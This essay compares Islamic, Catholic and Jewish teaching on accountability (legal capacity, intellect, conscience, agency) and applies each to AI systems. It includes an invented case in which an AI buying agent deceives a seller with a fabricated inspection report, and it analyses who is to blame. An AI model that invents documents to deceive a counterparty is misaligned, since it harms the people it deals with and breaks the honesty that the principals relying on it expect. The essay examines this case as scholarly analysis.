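# Accountability in Islamic, Catholic and Jewish law and teaching, and what it implies for AI systems

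## What accountability means and where the rules come from

Islamic, Catholic and Jewish law and teaching all contain rules about who answers for an act. A sane adult has moral and religious duties, a horse has none, and a small child does not have them yet. An accountable person is a being that has duties and deserves blame, punishment or reward for how it meets them. An instrument is a thing through which a person acts and which bears no responsibility itself. Jurists and theologians worked out most of these rules centuries ago, for children, people of unsound mind, messengers, animals and property. Since 2019, rabbis, Vatican officials, an international academy of Muslim jurists and Pope Leo XIV have each taken a position on how the rules apply to artificial intelligence.

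### Four questions in one word

"Accountability" covers four matters that people often run together:

- Obligation: who can have duties?
- Blame: who deserves reproach or punishment for breaking them?
- Payment: who must make good a loss? This duty is liability, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.
- Representation: who can act for another person, so that the act counts as that person's own?

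The answer to all of these questions is usually the same adult, so the differences between them are easy to miss. A courier who runs a red light and dents a car had a duty to stop, deserves the blame, may have to pay for the damage, and was delivering the parcel on someone else's behalf. With other beings, the answers differ from one question to the next.

Suppose a girl of five inherits a house. *The Legally Accountable Person* (Mahmood, 2025) describes how Islamic jurists split her legal capacity (*ahliyya*) in two. She has the capacity to hold rights and duties from birth, and a limited form of it before then. So she owns the house, and other people can hold claims against her, which her guardian answers. The capacity to act comes later and in stages. At five, a sale she makes herself has no effect. From about seven, once she understands that a sale transfers ownership, some of her dealings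 have partial validity. Only with puberty and a sound mind does she come fully under religious obligation (*taklif*) and become a *mukallaf*, a person who must pray and fast and who answers for failing to. At five, she can therefore be a party to a debt without being open to blame, and she cannot represent anyone because she cannot yet deal for herself.

A haulage company differs from the child on almost every point. In modern commercial law it signs contracts, owes tax, pays for damage its drivers cause, and can arrange a shipment on a customer's behalf. It can do these things because it has legal personality, the status of being able to hold rights and debts. It is harder to say whether a company can be blamed. Some states convict companies of crimes and fine them, but a company has no conscience, and when one does something shameful people tend to look for the manager who decided on it.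 Philosophers still disagree about whether the company itself bears any blame beyond that of its managers.

So a being can owe money without deserving blame. This is true of a child because she has not yet developed the capacity for understanding and choice, and of a company because human beings must always supply them. A law that only gave an AI system legal personality would put the system in the company's position. It could owe a debt, but whether it could be at fault would remain as open as before.

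### Two meanings of "agent"

Moral philosophers and lawyers use the word "agent" in nearly opposite senses. A moral agent decides freely and answers for the decision. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, uses the word in this sense and applies it only to people, not to machines. A legal agent is someone whom another person, the principal, appoints to act in the principal's place, so that the agent's acts count for that purpose as the principal's. One person is often both. When an estate agent signs a contract of sale, her signature binds the owner of the house, but if she lies to the buyer about damp, she is responsible for the lie, even if the owner also has to answer for it.

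Computer scientists use "agent" in their own sense, for an AI system that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision. As of late 2026, people and businesses use AI agents to write and run software, search the web, deal with customers, compare offers and place orders. A person sets the goal and the system chooses the steps, often without anyone checking each one.

Calling an AI system an "agent" does not settle whether it is one in the moral or the legal sense. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* uses both vocabularies. It ascribes full moral causality to "personal agents, not artificial ones", and later holds the users of AI responsible for "the power they have delegated". Delegation is a legal term, and people normally delegate to other people. Jewish and Muslim jurists have to settle whether anyone can delegate to a machine or can only use it, the former under the rules of *shelichut*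 (legal agency) and the latter under their own rules of agency.

### How much each source weighs

None of the three traditions has a single position on AI, and they differ in who can settle a disputed question. A pope can do so for Catholics. No office has that power over all Sunni Muslims, and none has had it over all Jews since the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, lost its authority. A reader told that "Islam" or "Judaism" has ruled on AI therefore needs to know which body ruled and whom the ruling binds.

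For Muslims the Qur'an, as the word of God, is the highest source. The second is the Sunna, the practice of the Prophet Muhammad, which scholars know mainly through hadith, reports of what he said and did. Scholars grade each hadith, largely by the reliability of the people who passed it on, so two hadith on the same subject may carry very different weight. Much of the law is in neither source. Jurists derived it by consensus, analogy and other forms of *ijtihad* (independent legal reasoning), and their work developed into schools: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali among Sunnis, and the Ja'fari school among most Shi'a. The schools share their main sources but reach different results. Jurists disagree even about the age at which the girl with the house becomes accountable. When physical signs don't settle the question, most put puberty at fifteen for both sexes, while Abu Hanifa, the founder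 of the Hanafi school, put it at seventeen for girls and eighteen for boys, as Mahmood records.

New questions now often go to fiqh academies, standing councils of jurists (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence). The best known is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states. In a foreword to the academy's collected resolutions (2024), the organization's secretary general, Hissein Brahim Taha, called the academy the primary reference of jurisprudence for the member states. Under its statute, each state nominates one jurist, the council decides by majority vote, and its members must consider the views of the different schools.

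The rulings of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy carry weight because of who makes them. About 230 scholars and experts from more than 60 countries attended its session in Doha in May 2025, and the Academy (2025) presented the coming resolutions as guidance for decision-makers and leaders. A government that wants its courts to apply a resolution has to write it into law. A fatwa, the opinion of a qualified scholar, is not legally binding either, according to *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a guide from the Malaysian university UMK. Twelver Shi'a practice is stricter, since lay believers choose a senior living scholar and follow his rulings.

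At the Doha session, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy also adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), under which developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions that include a lawful purpose and honesty about its use. The academy recommended a study of legal personality for AI, leaving open the question that bears most directly on who answers for it.

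Catholics have a living teaching authority, the magisterium, which consists of the pope and the bishops in communion with him. *Donum Veritatis* (Vatican, 1990), an instruction on the work of theologians, sorts the magisterium's teachings by the assent they require. Catholics must believe with faith what the Church declares to be divinely revealed, and must firmly hold what it teaches definitively because of a close tie to revelation. Everything else the magisterium teaches on faith and morals requires "religious submission of will and intellect", which is more than outward compliance. Canon 752, printed with the Vatican's *Profession of Faith*, distinguishes this submission from the assent of faith. A theologian who cannot accept a teaching of this lowest grade may raise the difficulty with Church authorities but should not take it to the mass media.

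The Catholic documents that matter for AI differ in authority. The Catechism summarizes Catholic doctrine, and John Paul II (1992), in *Fidei Depositum*, declared it "a sure norm for teaching the faith". It includes teachings of every grade, and including a teaching does not raise its grade. Canon law is law in the ordinary sense, with courts and penalties, and the Latin Church and the Eastern Catholic Churches have separate codes. According to a guide in the Church Life Journal, an encyclical is a letter from the pope to the bishops, meant for all the faithful, and belongs to his ordinary teaching authority. A doctrinal note comes from a Vatican department. Under *Donum Veritatis*, texts from the doctrine office that the pope expressly approves share in his ordinary teaching authority, and Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* on 14 January 2025.

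The note and the encyclical thus belong to the same broad class, but the encyclical has more authority. According to Catholic Outlook's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas*, this gain in authority is a large part of what Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 added. According to the summary on the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page, the pope denied AI any role of "responsibility and supremacy over human intelligence" in the encyclical.

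*Donum Veritatis* concedes that Church interventions can mix solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that only time separates the two. The statement in *Antiqua et Nova* that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" is at least partly an estimate of the technology when the document appeared. The claim that only a human being is a moral agent rests on a much older account of the human person. A Catholic who follows AI research could therefore doubt the estimate without doubting the principle.

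Jewish law, or halakha, begins with the Written Torah, the five books of Moses, and the Oral Torah, the interpretation that tradition also traces to Moses. Around the year 200, Judah ha-Nasi compiled the Mishnah, the first comprehensive collection of that oral law. The Talmud, which records several centuries of rabbinic argument over the Mishnah, became the starting point for deciding legal questions, although it is not a code and often leaves disputes open. Later scholars wrote codes of practical law: Maimonides the *Mishneh Torah* in the twelfth century, Jacob ben Asher the *Tur* in the fourteenth, and Joseph Karo the *Shulchan Arukh* in the sixteenth. Karo's is the most widely accepted, and printed editions include notes by Moshe Isserles, who marked where Ashkenazi practice differs.

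The Jewish Virtual Library's *Codification of Law* explains that a halakhic code, unlike a modern civil code, does not replace earlier law, because each of its rules draws its force from an unbroken link to earlier ones. Maimonides hoped that readers would need no book besides the Torah and his own, but when a judge in Alexandria challenged him, he asked whether he had ever ordered everything written before it to be burned. A scholar today can still use the Talmud to argue against a code's ruling.

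Responsa, rabbis' written answers to actual questions, work much like case law. Aish's *The Rules of Jewish Law*, an Orthodox guide, treats a generally accepted responsum as binding precedent, though a recognised scholar may dispute it with ample proof from the Talmud. Rabbis also apply biblical law strictly and rabbinic law leniently in cases of doubt, according to My Jewish Learning, so the result for something as doubtful as an AI system may depend on which kind of law applies.

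While the Sanhedrin had its full powers, its majority vote made the law and disputes rarely lasted. Disputes multiplied as the Sanhedrin weakened. In the Talmud, a heavenly voice declares that the opinions of the schools of Hillel and Shammai, which had long disagreed, are both "the words of the living God", but that practice follows Hillel. Later disagreements have had no such authority to settle them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins summarises a responsum on AI and moral machines that the Conservative movement's law committee approved on 19 June 2019. Nevins concluded that a human being must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. The committee's approval counts only within the Conservative movement. Orthodox rabbis do not recognise its authority, though they could reach the same conclusion by their own reading.

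### Two cases

The rabbis of the Mishnah preferred cases to principles. To teach that people must not use their own land in ways that harm a neighbour, they ruled that nobody may dig a pit beside the neighbour's property or put salt or lime close to the neighbour's wall. Two invented cases can teach principles for AI in a similar way.

In Case A, a trader tells an AI agent to buy a used machine at a good price and lets it negotiate by email. The agent sends the seller an inspection report that lists faults the machine does not have. The seller believes the report and accepts 10,000 less than the machine is worth. The trader did not ask for a false report and learns of it only after the sale.

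In Case B, a driverless van on the road with nobody aboard breaks a neighbour's wall. The repair costs 10,000. The van's owner gave no instruction that would have taken it near the wall.

The sum is the same in both cases, so any difference in the answers has to come from the facts. Case A raises all four questions, because the agent deceived a person while doing work the trader had delegated to it. Is the purchase the trader's act, and if so, is the deception the trader's act as well? Calling the report a lie also assumes that the agent knew it was false. Case B involves no dealings between people and no deception, only a broken wall, a bill and perhaps somebody's carelessness. Across the two cases, the people who might have to answer include the trader, the van's owner and the companies that built the two systems. A jurist would also have to explain why the systems themselves do or do not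 belong on that list.

Jurists tend to give weight to earlier warnings, so it matters whether the trader had already caught the agent inventing documents and whether the van had left the road before, though neither fact is settled.

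## Intellect, maturity and choice in Islamic law

To blame the trader's AI agent for the false inspection report, a Muslim jurist would have to show that the agent is a *mukallaf*, a being whom God has placed under obligation. Classical jurists worked out the conditions for that status with children, sleepers and the insane in mind. The conditions are detailed enough to apply to a machine one at a time, although the answer is much clearer for some than for others.

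### How a duty reaches a person

In Islamic legal theory, people have duties because God has addressed them. Jurists call the address the *khitab* and the resulting legal obligation *taklif*. Surdi, Abdul Rahman and Ibrahim (2023), in *Mental Capacity in Islamic Law and Schizophrenia*, trace the steps from the address to an act. The address comes in the Qur'an, and the Sunna shows how to carry it out. A person has to understand it, imagine doing what it requires, form the intention and then act willingly. Someone who cannot understand the address has not disobeyed by failing to act on it.

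According to al-Amidi, a jurist and theologian who died in 1233, a person accountable for a command must understand what kind of command it is, that it comes from God and is binding, and how to perform it. A boy of four who copies his father's movements at prayer may know how to perform the prayer, but he doesn't know that God requires it.

The two conditions for taklif, a sound mind and puberty, appear in a well-known hadith in the collection of Abu Dawud. In it the Prophet says that the pen, which records a person's deeds, is "lifted" from three people: the sleeper until he wakes, the child until puberty and the insane person until reason returns. Because each exemption ends when the person gains or regains understanding, jurists took the hadith as evidence that obligation depends on understanding.

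### Why puberty stands in for intellect

The intellect (*'aql*) cannot be seen and develops gradually in children, so jurists needed a sign that any parent or judge could recognise. As Surdi and colleagues explain, they settled on puberty, after which they presumed that a person's intellect was fully formed unless something showed a defect. So a gifted girl of eleven who has not reached puberty has no duty to fast in Ramadan, while a slow but sane man of forty does. Similarly, travellers may shorten certain prayers because journeys are hard, and this applies even to easy journeys, since nobody could apply a rule that depended on each traveller's fatigue.

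The ages that jurists use when bodily signs are absent show that this is largely a working rule. Abu Hanifa's limit for girls was seventeen, while most Ja'fari jurists make a girl accountable at nine lunar years. The eight-year gap presumably doesn't reflect different views about when a girl's mind matures.

In the classical legal books, as Surdi and colleagues report them, a person with a formed intellect can understand speech, tell good from bad and benefit from harm, infer what is absent from what is present, and foresee where an act will lead. Jurists judged intellect by behaviour. A sane person spoke in an orderly way and acted as the situation called for, while an insane person said and did things that defeated their own purpose. Most of these abilities are as useful in trade as in worship. The requirement most closely tied to religion is al-Amidi's, that a person understand that the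 command comes from God and is binding.

### The stages of capacity

A person comes under obligation gradually because the two kinds of legal capacity (*ahliyya*) have different foundations. The capacity to hold rights and duties (*ahliyyat al-wujub*) depends only on being alive, while the capacity to act (*ahliyyat al-ada'*) depends on a sound mind. A man who loses his reason therefore still owns his house but can no longer sell it.

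| Stage | Holding rights and duties | Acting with legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before birth | Partial: a foetus can inherit or receive a bequest, provided it is born alive | None |
| Birth to about seven | Full, with a guardian managing any property | None |
| About seven to puberty | Full | Partial |
| Puberty with a sound mind | Full | Full in worship and in answering for wrongs |
| Sound judgement with money | Full | Full, including control of one's own property |

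Children usually reach discernment at seven, but Mahmood notes that a child is discerning whenever they can understand speech and reply to it. Parents should tell such a child to pray, and the prayer is valid, but a child who refuses commits no sin. Jurists sort the child's property dealings by their likely effect. The child can accept a gift without the guardian's approval, since a gift can only help. A sale needs that approval because it might turn out well or badly. Giving property away has no legal effect. Surdi and colleagues report the same reduced capacity for an adult with a partial mental impairment (*'atah*) who still knows what buying and selling are. Such an adult must also compensate people he harms, as a child's estate must.

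A person past puberty can be accountable for his actions without yet controlling his own money. The Qur'an (4:6) tells guardians to test orphans and to hand over their property once they show sound judgement, so a young man can owe prayers and answer for theft while his guardian still holds his inheritance. Abu Hanifa thought the guardian had to hand it over when the young man reached twenty-five, even if he still lacked sound judgement.

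### What suspends capacity

Jurists call the conditions that interrupt capacity "impediments" (*'awarid*), and their effects differ. A sleeper cannot understand the law's command, so he does not sin by missing the dawn prayer, but he owes it when he wakes. The same applies to someone who forgets a prayer. Insanity removes the duty to worship entirely while it lasts, and it makes contracts void.

Coercion is a different case because a coerced person understands what he is doing but does not consent to it. The Qur'an (16:106) excuses a believer who denies his faith under force while his heart stays firm. Jurists do not extend this excuse to murder, so a man who kills an innocent person to save his own life still sins.

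The International Islamic Fiqh Academy restated the rules for mental illness in May 2025, at the same session that produced its resolution on AI. Under its *Resolution No. 261 (6/26) The Effect of psychological Illness on Legal aptitude* (2025), a mentally ill adult is accountable until a competent authority shows otherwise. He loses the capacity to act if he can no longer understand, or no longer discern, or no longer control what he does. If these abilities are weak but present, his capacity is reduced. Psychiatrists assess the illness, and a judge decides on the capacity. The academy thus defined capacity by what a person can do and let experts test for it.

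A person with full capacity must also intend what he does. The Prophet says in a famous hadith that actions depend on intentions. Someone who goes without food from dawn to sunset has fasted only if he intended to fast. The same rule separates a lie from a mistake, so a man who passes on a false report in good faith has not sinned.

### Whether obligation needs a free power to act

Jurists could mostly assume that sane adults choose what they do, but theologians found this harder to explain. If God creates everything, He seems to create human acts too, so it is unclear why He should punish anyone for them. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article applying classical Islamic theology (*kalam*) to machine reasoning, sets out the main schools' answers.

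The Mu'tazilites, who emerged in the eighth century, argued that God would be unjust to punish people for acts He had made Himself. They concluded that people must produce their own acts by a real power. 'Abd al-Jabbar, a leading Mu'tazilite who died in 1025, defined the mukallaf as living, knowing, willing and capable, with the ability to direct an act "in one way rather than another". He noted that people praise a benefactor and blame a wrongdoer but do not blame a man for being ugly, and argued that the difference must be that the wrongdoer brought his act about.

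Ash'arite theologians replied that this would make every human being a second creator. They said that God creates the act and the person "acquires" it (*kasb*). Al-Amidi, whose analysis of understanding sounds demanding, was an Ash'arite, and he held that human power has no real effect on the act. For the Ash'arites, people are still obligated because obligation comes from God's command, and an act is good because God commands it. Al-Ash'ari, the school's founder, accepted that God could command what a person is unable to do, though some later Ash'arites disagreed. The Maturidis took a middle position, in which God creates the act and the person truly performs it. The theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi called the question "at once obscure and deep".

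Mu'tazilites and Ash'arites disagree about whether human reason can hold God to a standard of justice. Mu'tazilites think it can, so they insist that blame requires the power to have done otherwise, while Ash'arites have no reason to insist on this. The dispute made little difference in human courts, because judges of every school punished thieves and excused the insane, but it matters more for machines.

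### An AI system, condition by condition

If 'aql means skill at reasoning, current AI systems have a good deal of it. They draw inferences, produce orderly speech, predict consequences and can explain the difference between a sale and a loan. *Kalām, Humans and AI* grants that machines have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. A classical judge who treated disordered speech as a sign of insanity would not find that sign in an ordinary conversation with an AI assistant. On this reading, it would be awkward to deny intellect to such a system while granting it to every sane adult, including those who reason poorly.

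The article answers that 'aql, in Islamic thought, is a faculty for recognising God and judging right and wrong, not only for calculating. It belongs with the heart, the soul and the spirit, which machines lack. Harris and Azlan, in *The Question of Intelligence in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, also draw on the Islamic idea of intellect, and side with philosophers who deny that anyone can build a thinking machine. Many Muslims will find this sufficient, but it has a weakness as a legal test, because no judge can examine a soul. For that reason, jurists relied on outward signs, namely puberty and orderly conduct.

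Al-Amidi's list requires a mukallaf to grasp a rule as binding on himself, with his own reward and punishment in view. An AI system can report that God forbids lying, quote the verses and describe the reward and punishment that Muslims expect, but to do this it only needs to represent the rule as binding on Muslims. It is also hard to say what paradise or hellfire would mean for a program. Some systems refuse to lie when a user asks them to, but their developers trained them to refuse, so the refusal does not show whether the system grasps a duty or has only acquired a habit.

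The same difficulty affects every sign that jurists relied on. When a child begins to speak sensibly, adults infer understanding, because in humans the two occur together. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of sensible human writing, so it would speak sensibly whether or not it understood anything in the required sense. Sensible speech is therefore much weaker evidence of 'aql in a machine than in a child. This is a reason to withhold the status, but it does not prove that the intellect is missing.

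AI systems have no convincing equivalent of puberty. Their lack of a human body cannot be decisive by itself, since puberty is only a sign of mature intellect and Islamic teaching places jinn under obligation too. But without such a sign, jurists have no threshold for when obligation begins. Neither a release date nor an exam pass mark would supply one, because a release date reflects a commercial decision and an exam measures skill, which is not in doubt. A model also does not grow up as a child does, since a company trains it, releases it and replaces it some months later.

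The impediments to legal capacity fit AI systems no better. Sitiris and Busari (2024) observe in *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective* that a robot does not pass through the human stages of capacity and that forgetfulness, insanity and sleep do not apply to it. An impediment interrupts a capacity that a person already has or is developing. An AI agent left idle overnight has no missed duties to make up when a user restarts it, unlike a person who sleeps through a prayer and must perform it on waking.

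The old theological dispute begins to matter on the question of choice. Sitiris and Busari argue that robots do not choose as human beings do, because their decisions come from human programming. This description is a little out of date, since developers train modern systems on data and often cannot foresee what those systems will do. Even with that corrected, the argument relies on something like the Mu'tazilite condition that the agent must originate its own act. An Ash'arite can hardly use this argument, because he believes that every human decision also comes from outside the human being.

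Ash'arites have a simpler reason for excluding machines, because they can say that God has not addressed them. They do not need to settle what goes on inside the system. That is not enough for Mu'tazilites, who hold that reason alone, without any prophet, shows an intelligent being that injustice is wrong and that it ought to know God. *Kalām, Humans and AI* relies mainly on Mu'tazilite ideas to exclude AI, yet Mu'tazilite theology leaves more room for an accountable machine than Ash'arite theology does, because if a system ever had real intellect and real power over its acts, it would have duties at once. The article's case therefore depends on its description of present systems, and it limits its conclusion to what AI has shown "so far".

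Intention is the hardest condition to judge from outside. The trader's agent had the goal of a low price and chose steps towards it, which looks like purpose. Jurists mean more than this by *niyya* (intention), which in worship includes doing the act for God's sake. For an ordinary lie, though, they require only that the speaker knows the statement is false and means the hearer to believe it. Research into the agent's internal workings might one day show something close to that. The agent would still lack the understanding of a binding command that makes lying a sin.

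### Jurists who refuse, and those who leave room

Muslim scholars who have written about AI overwhelmingly deny that it can be mukallaf. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam* (Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey, covers 33 papers from the Doha session of May 2025, one of which Mohd Subri had presented. The eight papers that dealt with legal capacity all denied that AI is mukallaf, on the grounds that it lacks a complete intellect, free will and moral awareness. They added that it has no *dhimma*, the seat to which debts attach. It follows that an AI system cannot perform a valid act of worship or make a contract in its own right.

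The eight papers agree, but some more firmly than others. Ashaari and colleagues class four as firm, two as moderate and two as open to some degree. The papers also carry less weight than a ruling. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy heard them all and adopted a resolution on AI without deciding on AI's capacity.

Others outside the academy reach the same verdict. *The Shariah Guidelines for Programmers and Users in the Artificial Intelligence System*, which Albada (2025) wrote as a master's student in jurisprudence, assumes that AI remains a tool however complex it becomes. Albada worries that people will try to escape responsibility by claiming that the machine acted on its own. The worry is sensible, but it gives no reason to think that the machine lacks intellect. A group of people can share responsibility, so blaming the machine would not by itself excuse its owner.

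AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that AI may pass on settled rulings, as a child can by reading from a book, but must not issue its own. They try to make this case without any theory of the mind. They argue that a scholar who issues a ruling forms an intention, can explain his reasoning and is held to it by others, and answers for the ruling before God and the community. A model does none of this, and its output has no accountable author. They reject the objection that teachers and culture "program" a scholar much as data shape a model, but say their case would hold even if the comparison were sound.

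This argument is persuasive for religious rulings, since a questioner needs somebody who will answer for the advice. As an argument about capacity in general, it is nearly circular. Scholars bear liability because jurists already regard them as accountable, so a model's lack of liability cannot explain why it is not accountable. The point about reasoning is stronger because it relies less on that assumption. Models can now write out their reasoning at length, but as AbuTaleb and colleagues note, even the models' makers cannot fully trace how an answer came about, so a written explanation may not be the real one.

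One paper in the survey leaves open three possibilities: that AI has no capacity at all, that it has a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or that it might reach a capacity to act in some settings. Jurists might then recognise what an AI system does in managing property or carrying out automated contracts, but never in matters that require intention and moral awareness. Responsibility would stay with the makers, owners and users in layers. Sitiris and Busari also ask whether a robot could count as a minor with a guardian, and find that it lacks the traits for full natural capacity.

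The comparison with the discerning child is useful. The rule for a child's dealings would make a workable policy for the trader's agent, which could accept free offers on its own, would need approval for each purchase and could not give anything away. Islamic law also allows correction without blame. A parent teaches a child of eight not to lie, although the lie is not yet recorded against the child. Similarly, a developer can retrain a deceptive system without assuming that it has sinned.

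The comparison fails because a guardian checks a child's bargains to protect the child's money, while a trader checks his machine agent's bargains to protect his own. The child's partial capacity to act also builds on a full capacity to hold property, which the child has had since birth and the machine has never had. Jurists could still borrow the approval rule, but it would only limit what the machine may do for the trader and would give the machine no standing.

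Sitiris and Busari also suggest interdiction (*hajr*), a restriction on someone's legal dealings. Hanafi jurists allowed it for some sane adults who endanger the public: the reckless mufti, the ignorant physician and the bankrupt who hires out transport he cannot supply. An unreliable AI system is somewhat like the ignorant physician. But interdiction takes away a legal capacity that someone has, and an AI system has none, so a government ban on a dangerous system is not interdiction.

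Ashaari and colleagues criticize most of the papers they reviewed for discussing "AI" without separating narrow systems, built for one kind of task, from a general intelligence that could reason across all kinds. They consider the refusal clearly right for narrow systems such as spam filters and basic chatbots. Agents that can both write software and bargain over machinery already fall outside that description. For general intelligence they give a different reason, that a man-made thing has no spirit (*ruh*) and no taklif from God. That reason would hold however much AI improved, whereas a refusal based on a lack of understanding and choice would require jurists to keep reassessing the machines.

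### Who is to blame in Case A

The view shared by nearly all these jurists implies that the trader's AI agent is not to blame. It is not a mukallaf, so the false report is not a sin on its part, and a judge cannot punish it.

The sin does not pass automatically to the trader. The Qur'an (6:164) teaches that no soul bears another's burden, and he neither asked for the report nor knew of it. But if he had already caught the agent inventing documents and still let it negotiate unsupervised, he is at fault for recklessness. Once he learns what happened, he knows that the seller gave up 10,000 because of faults that do not exist. If he then keeps quiet and keeps the money, he is responsible for the deception, and he has the intellect, maturity and choice needed to be held accountable for it.

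The agent's developers are in a similar position. AbuTaleb and colleagues compare them to physicians, who are accountable both to God and in court for harm they could have foreseen. By this comparison, a company would deserve blame if it knew its agents forged documents and still sold those agents for negotiation.

If nobody knew and nobody was careless, nobody has sinned. Jurists can accept that result, as they do when a toddler breaks a neighbour's jar. The neighbour can still claim the price of the jar, and the seller's claim to his 10,000 does not depend on anyone being at fault either.

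## Knowledge, freedom and conscience in Catholic teaching

Catholic moralists more often begin with the act and ask how far the person who did it must answer for it, whereas Muslim jurists begin with the person and ask whether God has placed them under obligation. Catholic moralists call this degree of responsibility imputability. It can differ between two people who do the same thing, depending on factors set out in the Catechism and canon law. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* and Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* have since given reasons why a machine cannot be held responsible in this way.

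### Voluntary acts

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defines freedom as the power, rooted in reason and will, to act or refrain and to choose one act over another. The Mu'tazilite 'Abd al-Jabbar described the *mukallaf* in much the same way. People deserve praise or blame for their acts to the extent that those acts are voluntary. Ignorance, inattention, duress, fear, habit, excessive attachments and other psychological or social pressures can reduce or remove a person's responsibility. A man who has gambled for twenty years and empties the family savings account has done wrong, but a confessor may blame him less than a man who coolly took the money to impress a friend.

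People also answer for some things they did not intend. An act is indirectly voluntary when it results from neglecting something the person should have known or done, such as an accident a driver causes because he never learned the traffic laws. A bad side effect is imputable only if the person could foresee and avoid it, as when a drunk driver kills someone. A mother who wears herself out nursing a sick child also foresees her exhaustion, but she is not at fault because she merely tolerates it for the child's sake.

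Under the Catechism, a mortal sin, which deprives a person of God's grace, requires grave matter, full knowledge and deliberate consent. Full knowledge includes knowing that the act is sinful and opposed to God's law. If the matter is grave but the knowledge or consent is incomplete, the sin is venial, a lesser kind that does not break the relationship with God. Deliberately avoiding the knowledge does not reduce a person's guilt, since pretended ignorance makes a sin more voluntary. Catholics may judge that an act is gravely wrong, but they must leave judgement of the person to God.

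Ignorance of the basic moral principles is no excuse, because Catholics believe that God has written them in everyone's conscience. This puts Catholic teaching closer to the Mu'tazilites than to the Ash'arites, for whom machines are not accountable simply because God has not addressed them. A Catholic who believes that reason can discover the moral law has to explain what a machine lacks that it would need to discover it.

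### The judgement of conscience

The Catechism defines conscience as a judgement of reason by which a person recognises the moral quality of a particular act, before, during or after doing it. For example, an estate agent selling a client's damp house knows that deceiving people is wrong, sees that her silence would deceive the buyer, and judges that she must mention the damp. If she keeps quiet anyway, she still judges afterwards that she did wrong, and knows that she ought to ask forgiveness.

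The Catechism teaches that people must be "sufficiently present" to themselves to hear their conscience, so the Church urges them to examine their own conduct. The Catechism also teaches that conscience enables people to take responsibility for their acts.

An AI system can write out every step of the estate agent's reasoning. If a user asked about the damp, most current assistants would probably state the principle, apply it and recommend telling the buyer. The Catholic case against machine responsibility therefore has to be that the system has not recognised anything, even when everything it writes is correct.

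### Use of reason in canon law

Canon lawyers need rules that a court can apply, so the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* sets an age. A child under seven is an infant and is not responsible for herself. From seven, the law presumes that she has the use of reason. A Catholic girl of eight can therefore sin, whereas under Islamic law a girl of eight who refuses to pray is usually not sinning. The Code treats an adult who habitually lacks the use of reason as an infant.

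Punishment requires more than the use of reason. Pope Francis revised the penal part of the code in 2021. The Vatican (2021) published the new text on 1 June, and it took effect on 8 December (Gray, 2022, *Book VI Comparison*). Canon 1321 now begins with the presumption of innocence. A court can punish only an external breach of the law that is gravely imputable to the offender through malice or culpable negligence, and it can punish negligence only where a particular law provides for that. Once the breach is certain, the court presumes that the offender was responsible unless something suggests otherwise.

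Canon law does not penalize anyone under 16, and it gives 16- and 17-year-olds lighter penalties. Blameless ignorance, physical force and unforeseeable accidents also exempt a person, but ignorance never helps an offender who was grossly careless about learning the law or chose not to learn it. Grave fear exempts too, unless the act is intrinsically evil or tends to harm souls, in which case the court only reduces the penalty. Muslim jurists similarly refuse to excuse a man who kills under threat.

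Church penalties apply to the faithful, who join the Church through baptism, so no Church court could try an AI system. Canon 1322 is still a useful comparison. Under it, people who habitually lack reason cannot commit an offence, "even though they appeared sane" when they broke the law. A theologian could argue that AI also lacks reason, however sensibly it behaves. But a court establishes that a person lacks reason from that person's history, usually with the help of doctors, and an AI system's history may consist of months of orderly work. The theologian would need other evidence that the system lacks reason.

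### Intelligence as a faculty of the whole person

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican looks for that other way in the meaning of "intelligence". AI researchers generally call a system intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Christian thinkers use the word more broadly. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, distinguished reason, which works step by step towards a judgement, from intellect, the inward grasp of a truth. The Vatican treats both as activities of a whole person, whose "rational" nature also includes willing, loving, choosing and the bodily functions connected with them.

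The Vatican then compares AI with this account. AI systems process quantitative data by computation and learn from vast datasets that include records of human experience. People learn by living in a body among other people, and can gain wisdom from an illness or an embrace of reconciliation. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that people should regard it as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

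The Vatican holds that only the human being is "truly a moral agent", one who exercises freedom in making decisions and accepts the consequences. In its view, only a human being is self-aware enough to listen to conscience and follow it, a condition that closely matches the Catechism's. It calls generative AI "a tool, not a person" and complains that people who work on AI blur the difference by describing software in human terms. An early paragraph of the Vatican's note does this too, describing AI as designed to make "certain choices autonomously". Pope Francis, whom the note quotes, addressed this by distinguishing a machine's choice among options from a decision that a person makes in the heart.

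A critic can object that the Vatican rules out thinking machines by definition, because it holds that thinking requires a body and a heart, and so shows nothing new about computers. This objection seems fair when applied to problem-solving but weaker when applied to blame, which depends on parts of human intelligence that the functional definition omits. The trader's agent needed only skill to forge an inspection report, but to be guilty it would also have had to recognise that it was wronging the seller.

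The requirement to accept consequences also makes more sense when we consider that people have bodies. Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, reads the encyclical as tying conscience and embodiment to vulnerability. The estate agent can lose her licence and suffer sleepless nights. A company can shut down a dishonest AI agent, but it is far from clear that the agent loses anything.

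### What Leo XIV denies and what he admits

In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV cautions that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and that even developers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. He describes the systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not design every detail but create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". The systems' internal representations and processes, he writes, remain unknown "at present".

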